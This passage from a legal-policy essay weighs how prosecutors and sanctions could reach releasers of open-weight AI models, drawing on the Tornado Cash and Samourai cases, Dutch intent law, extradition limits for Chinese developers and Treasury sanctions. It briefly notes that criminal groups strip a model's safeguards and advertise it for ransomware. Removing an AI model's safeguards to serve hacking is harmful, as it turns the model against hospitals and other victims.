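Restraint by U.S. federal authorities does not bind prosecutors abroad. In May 2024 a Dutch court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted Tornado Cash's co-founder Alexey Pertsev of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges rejected the argument that the pools ran by themselves, reasoning that the founders were responsible for the result because the pools did what they had designed them to do.

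Storm's jury could not agree on a laundering charge over the same software. Differences in the law of intent may partly explain the different outcomes. Dutch courts treat a person who knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result as having intended it, whereas American law would usually call that recklessness. A developer who publishes a model even though she expects some gang to use it for hacking has a good defence to an American charge of aiding and abetting, but a Dutch prosecutor could argue that she accepted the risk and therefore intended the hacking.

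The argument would still be weaker than it was against Pertsev, because most of what people do with a language model is unrelated to hacking. Pertsev has also appealed, and Dutch appeal judges can reconsider the facts as well as the law. He left custody in February 2025, under electronic monitoring, to prepare his appeal.

An American who released an open-weight model would have some protection from Dutch prosecution if she stayed at home, because the United States normally extradites people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. She would lose that protection if she travelled to the Netherlands for a conference.

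### Releasers in China

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The CFAA covers hacking into an American hospital's computers wherever the offender is, but American prosecutors have no practical way to bring a Chinese developer to court. The two countries have no extradition treaty, and Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens.

A grand jury can indict someone who is absent, but federal rules don't allow a trial to begin without the defendant. In 2014 prosecutors indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. Roman Semenov, the third Tornado Cash founder, was still at large after his indictment. For defendants abroad, an indictment mainly restricts where they can travel, but it can also lead to arrest. Portuguese police arrested William Hill, one of the Samourai founders, at the United States' request.

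Arresting a prominent Chinese executive in a third country on an American charge can cause a diplomatic dispute. Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the telecoms company Huawei, on an American fraud charge in December 2018, and China detained two Canadians within days. Meng spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver before she reached an agreement with prosecutors and went home. Arresting the founder of a Chinese AI company would probably cause a similar dispute, and the charge would be harder to prove. Prosecutors accused Meng of making false statements herself, but they would have to hold the founder responsible for a stranger's hacking.

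Sanctions are easier to impose because they don't require a trial. The Treasury can sanction foreigners who provide technological support for serious hacking of American targets. *Van Loon* would be less of an obstacle than it was with Tornado Cash, because the Treasury could sanction the company itself and would not have to treat unowned code as property. Sanctions would bar Americans from paying for the company's hosted service, and Hugging Face, an American business, would probably take down the company's models. Existing copies would keep working, and Chinese sites such as ModelScope could still offer the files. The company might argue that the weights are exempt, because Congress has excluded "information or informational materials" from the main sanctions statute.

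Trade restrictions give some idea of how much pressure a Chinese company can withstand. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted American exports to Zhipu AI, citing links to China's military. Six months later Zhipu published the weights of a new model, GLM-4.5. A company can therefore lose much of its access to American technology and still release models that Americans can download. The restrictions weren't meant to stop Zhipu from publishing, however, so the case doesn't show how a company would respond to a penalty aimed at releases.

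Prosecutors can do more about operators. American courts have jurisdiction over a person in Ohio who uses a Chinese model to break into a hospital, and Trump's June order clearly applies.

### What the mixer arrests deterred

Even if prosecutors could charge few releasers, one case might discourage others. The mixer cases provide some evidence. Tornado Cash's traffic collapsed after the 2022 sanctions and Pertsev's arrest, and few users returned when the Treasury lifted the sanctions. Criminals were more persistent. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic reported that by March 2024, with the sanctions still in force and Storm awaiting trial, North Korean hackers were again laundering stolen coins through the mixer. The mixer concealed their funds less well than before because it had fewer other depositors.

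Prosecuting someone for releasing a model's weights would not have this benefit, because a gang's copy of the model works just as well after everyone else has stopped using theirs.

Developers with registered companies and public names withdrew fastest. Within weeks of the Samourai arrests in April 2024, ACINQ pulled its Phoenix wallet from the United States, and zkSNACKs, the company behind the Wasabi bitcoin wallet, announced that it would close its mixing server. Prosecutors had charged neither company. But Samourai's code was public, and anonymous developers used it to build a copy called Ashigaru, which has since restored mixing through its own server. Other people started servers for Wasabi users. The arrests therefore removed developers a victim's lawyer could contact and left more of the work to people nobody can identify.

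A prosecution would affect open-weight AI differently from privacy tools in one respect. If it frightened American companies into keeping their weights private, no anonymous group could train a replacement, because training a leading model costs far more than a few volunteers can raise. Criminals would still have the models that American companies had already published, along with new ones from China, and anonymous groups could afford to strip the safeguards from either. Researchers and small businesses could use the Chinese models too, but would have fewer American ones to choose from.

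A case against a group that strips a model's safeguards and advertises it for ransomware would do less damage to lawful research and would fit what Patel said the FBI should pursue. But such a group would be harder to find than a company with an office in San Francisco, which is one reason prosecutors under pressure after an attack might charge the company instead.
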